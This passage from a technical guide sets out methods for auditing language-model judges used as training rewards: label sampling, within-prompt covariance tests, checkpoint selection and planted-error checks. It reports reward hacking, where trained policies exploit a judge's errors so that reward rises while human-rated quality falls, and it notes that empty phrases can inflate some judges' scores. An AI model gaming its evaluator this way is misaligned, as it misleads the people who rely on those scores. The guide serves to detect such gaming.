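With sampling by verdict, estimating the true share takes 60% less work, but estimating the false-accept rate takes only 17% less. The reduction is smaller because the false-accept rate depends on false claims that the judge accepted, and these make up only 3% of accepted claims.

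A second judge helps people find the false claims that the first judge accepted. The last row is based on the assumption that the second judge flags 60% of the wrongly accepted claims and 5% of the rightly accepted ones. About a quarter of the claims it flags are then false, so people should label these at a much higher rate than the other accepted claims. They still have to label many of the claims that both judges accepted, because both may miss the same errors.

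All these figures assume that researchers know the best split in advance. In practice, they would need a pilot. Lee and colleagues start with about ten labeled items of each kind and use the observed error rates to divide the rest of the budget.

A team that cannot collect 900 labels per checkpoint can use 130–180 to find out whether the tuned model's claims are more accurate than the base model's, and by how much. It should not claim anything about whether the judge has changed, because with so few labels it could easily miss a doubling of false accepts.

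### Ranking answers to the same prompt

According to the covariance identity, the effect of the next round of training depends on whether higher-scoring answers to the same prompt are also better answers. Error rates on claims do not measure this. It can be tested by sampling two answers to each held-out prompt from the same checkpoint and having people rate both for accuracy and usefulness without seeing the scores. With 200 prompts, the share of pairs on which the metric and people agree has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

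The size of the differences matters as well as the order. Suppose the metric and people disagree on one pair in three, as follows.

| Pair | Difference in metric score | Difference in human rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −0.120 |

The metric scores the better answer higher in two of the three pairs, but the pair it gets wrong has the largest gap in metric score. Half the average product, which estimates the covariance within prompts, is therefore about −0.02, so further training would probably lower quality. A real test needs many more pairs. A few extreme pairs can dominate the result, so it helps to read those with the largest negative products, which are likely to show what the policy is learning to exploit.

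Researchers should run this test on each checkpoint separately, because the covariance can turn negative as training goes on.

### Choosing when to stop

The training reward does not help in deciding when to stop training. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the reward peaked at or within 25 steps of the final checkpoint, but in the two runs with the weak judge, the panel's score peaked around the middle of training.

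A developer can instead save checkpoints regularly and have people choose between them. Labeling answers from every checkpoint would be too expensive, but scores from a judge kept out of training can help the developer pick which ones to label. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel score answers to the same 300 prompts every 25 steps. People could then label answers from the base model, the checkpoint with the highest panel score, one checkpoint on either side of it, and the final model. Between human audits, the developer can track P(incorrect | newly credited) to detect whether the training judge is crediting answers that the panel would not.

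The judge kept out of training should come from a different model family than both the policy and the training judge. Landesberg and Narayan found that GPT-4o-mini overrated its own programs by 0.065 relative to test results, even after calibration on another policy.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared each member of their panel with human graders. The members' F1 scores of 79–81 out of 100 were within the range of agreement between people. That is good enough to choose checkpoints for labeling, but they did not test the panel members on answers from the policies they later trained.

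Using a judge or human labels to choose checkpoints is a mild form of optimization, so the scores that picked the winner are no longer an independent measure of it. If five checkpoints are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of three points, the best-looking one will appear, on average, about 3.5 points better than it is. The developer should therefore report results from new labels on new prompts, collected after choosing the checkpoint.

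### Planted errors

A much cheaper test is to insert known errors into correct answers and check whether the metric detects them. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (extended version, September 2026) describes a way to automate this, though its experiments date from 2025.

For each of 100 questions, a language model paraphrased a correct answer and then altered more and more of its facts, making five versions in all. In one example, the date of the Declaration of Independence first changes from July 4 to August 5, 1776, and by the last version the colonies are escaping Spanish rule. A metric should give each version a lower score than the one before.

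Metrics that split the answer into claims performed best, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.96 in the right direction. Language models that graded whole answers had correlations between 0.70 and 0.86. Some judge models with 7 billion parameters were among the weakest, but model size made little difference to the claim-based metrics.

The researchers also compared the automated alterations with an expert's alterations for 20 questions. Two evaluators, who did not know which were which, mostly found them equally suitable. However, the evaluators agreed with each other barely more than expected by chance (κ = 0.11), and some alterations did not change the answer to the question.

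This is a useful first test for a judge, and it works even better for catching accidental damage when a developer updates the judge's model or instructions. A metric that fails it should not be used as a reward. The test needs no new human labels, and the researcher knows where every error is.

Passing this test is only weak evidence that a judge works on a trained policy, though. The planted errors come from a model told to change facts, whereas the errors that matter are those that survived thousands of rounds of selection by the judge. The test also did not include edits that leave the facts unchanged. Its developers note earlier findings that appending empty phrases such as "the document discusses" can raise the scores some specialized judges give, and suggest adding such edits as a control.

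Planting errors in a trained model's own claims would be more informative. A language model can alter a date or name in each claim that annotators have already confirmed as true, while keeping the trained model's style. If the judge catches 90% of these planted errors at every checkpoint, but the share of natural errors it catches falls from 90% to 60%, then the trained model's remaining errors are of a kind the judge tends to miss, and style is not the problem. If the judge also catches fewer planted errors, the trained model's style is probably misleading it.

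### What each result calls for

Developers should decide how they will respond to the results before they see the labels, because a bad result from an expensive training run is tempting to explain away.

| Result on the trained model | Response |
|---|---|
| People rate its answers below an earlier checkpoint's | Stop and return to that checkpoint |
| Within-prompt covariance is zero or negative | Stop until the cause is clear |
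| False accepts have risen | Retrain or replace the judge before training further |
| False rejects have risen | Check the search results first, then the judge |
| Error rates are steady, but relevance, specificity or coverage has fallen | Change the reward |
| The extractor misses or repeats more claims | Repair the extractor and score every checkpoint again |
| Only κ has fallen | Keep the judge |
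| The intervals are too wide to tell | Label more claims or report a weaker conclusion |

A model can improve even when false accepts rise, as the one in the invented example did, so the rise alone is not a reason to discard it. But the rise does cast doubt on the next stage of training, when the policy has fewer ways left to raise its score without exploiting the judge's errors. The annotators' labels are useful for retraining the judge, but claims used in retraining can't also be used to validate the new version.

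A better judge and a better reward solve different problems, and a model may need both. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, training with the weak judge lowered overall quality by 2.3 points in medicine and 1.7 in science on a seven-point scale, while training with the strong judge lowered it by 1.0 and 0.3. Model judges gave these ratings without seeing the rubrics. The loss under the strong judge probably came at least partly from what the rubrics left out.

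When an audit finds both problems, it makes sense to change the reward first, because the policy will then write different text, and the judge's error rates on the old text may not apply to it. Developers can still add the mistakes already found to the judge's training data, but they should save most of the labeling budget for answers from the policy trained on the new reward.
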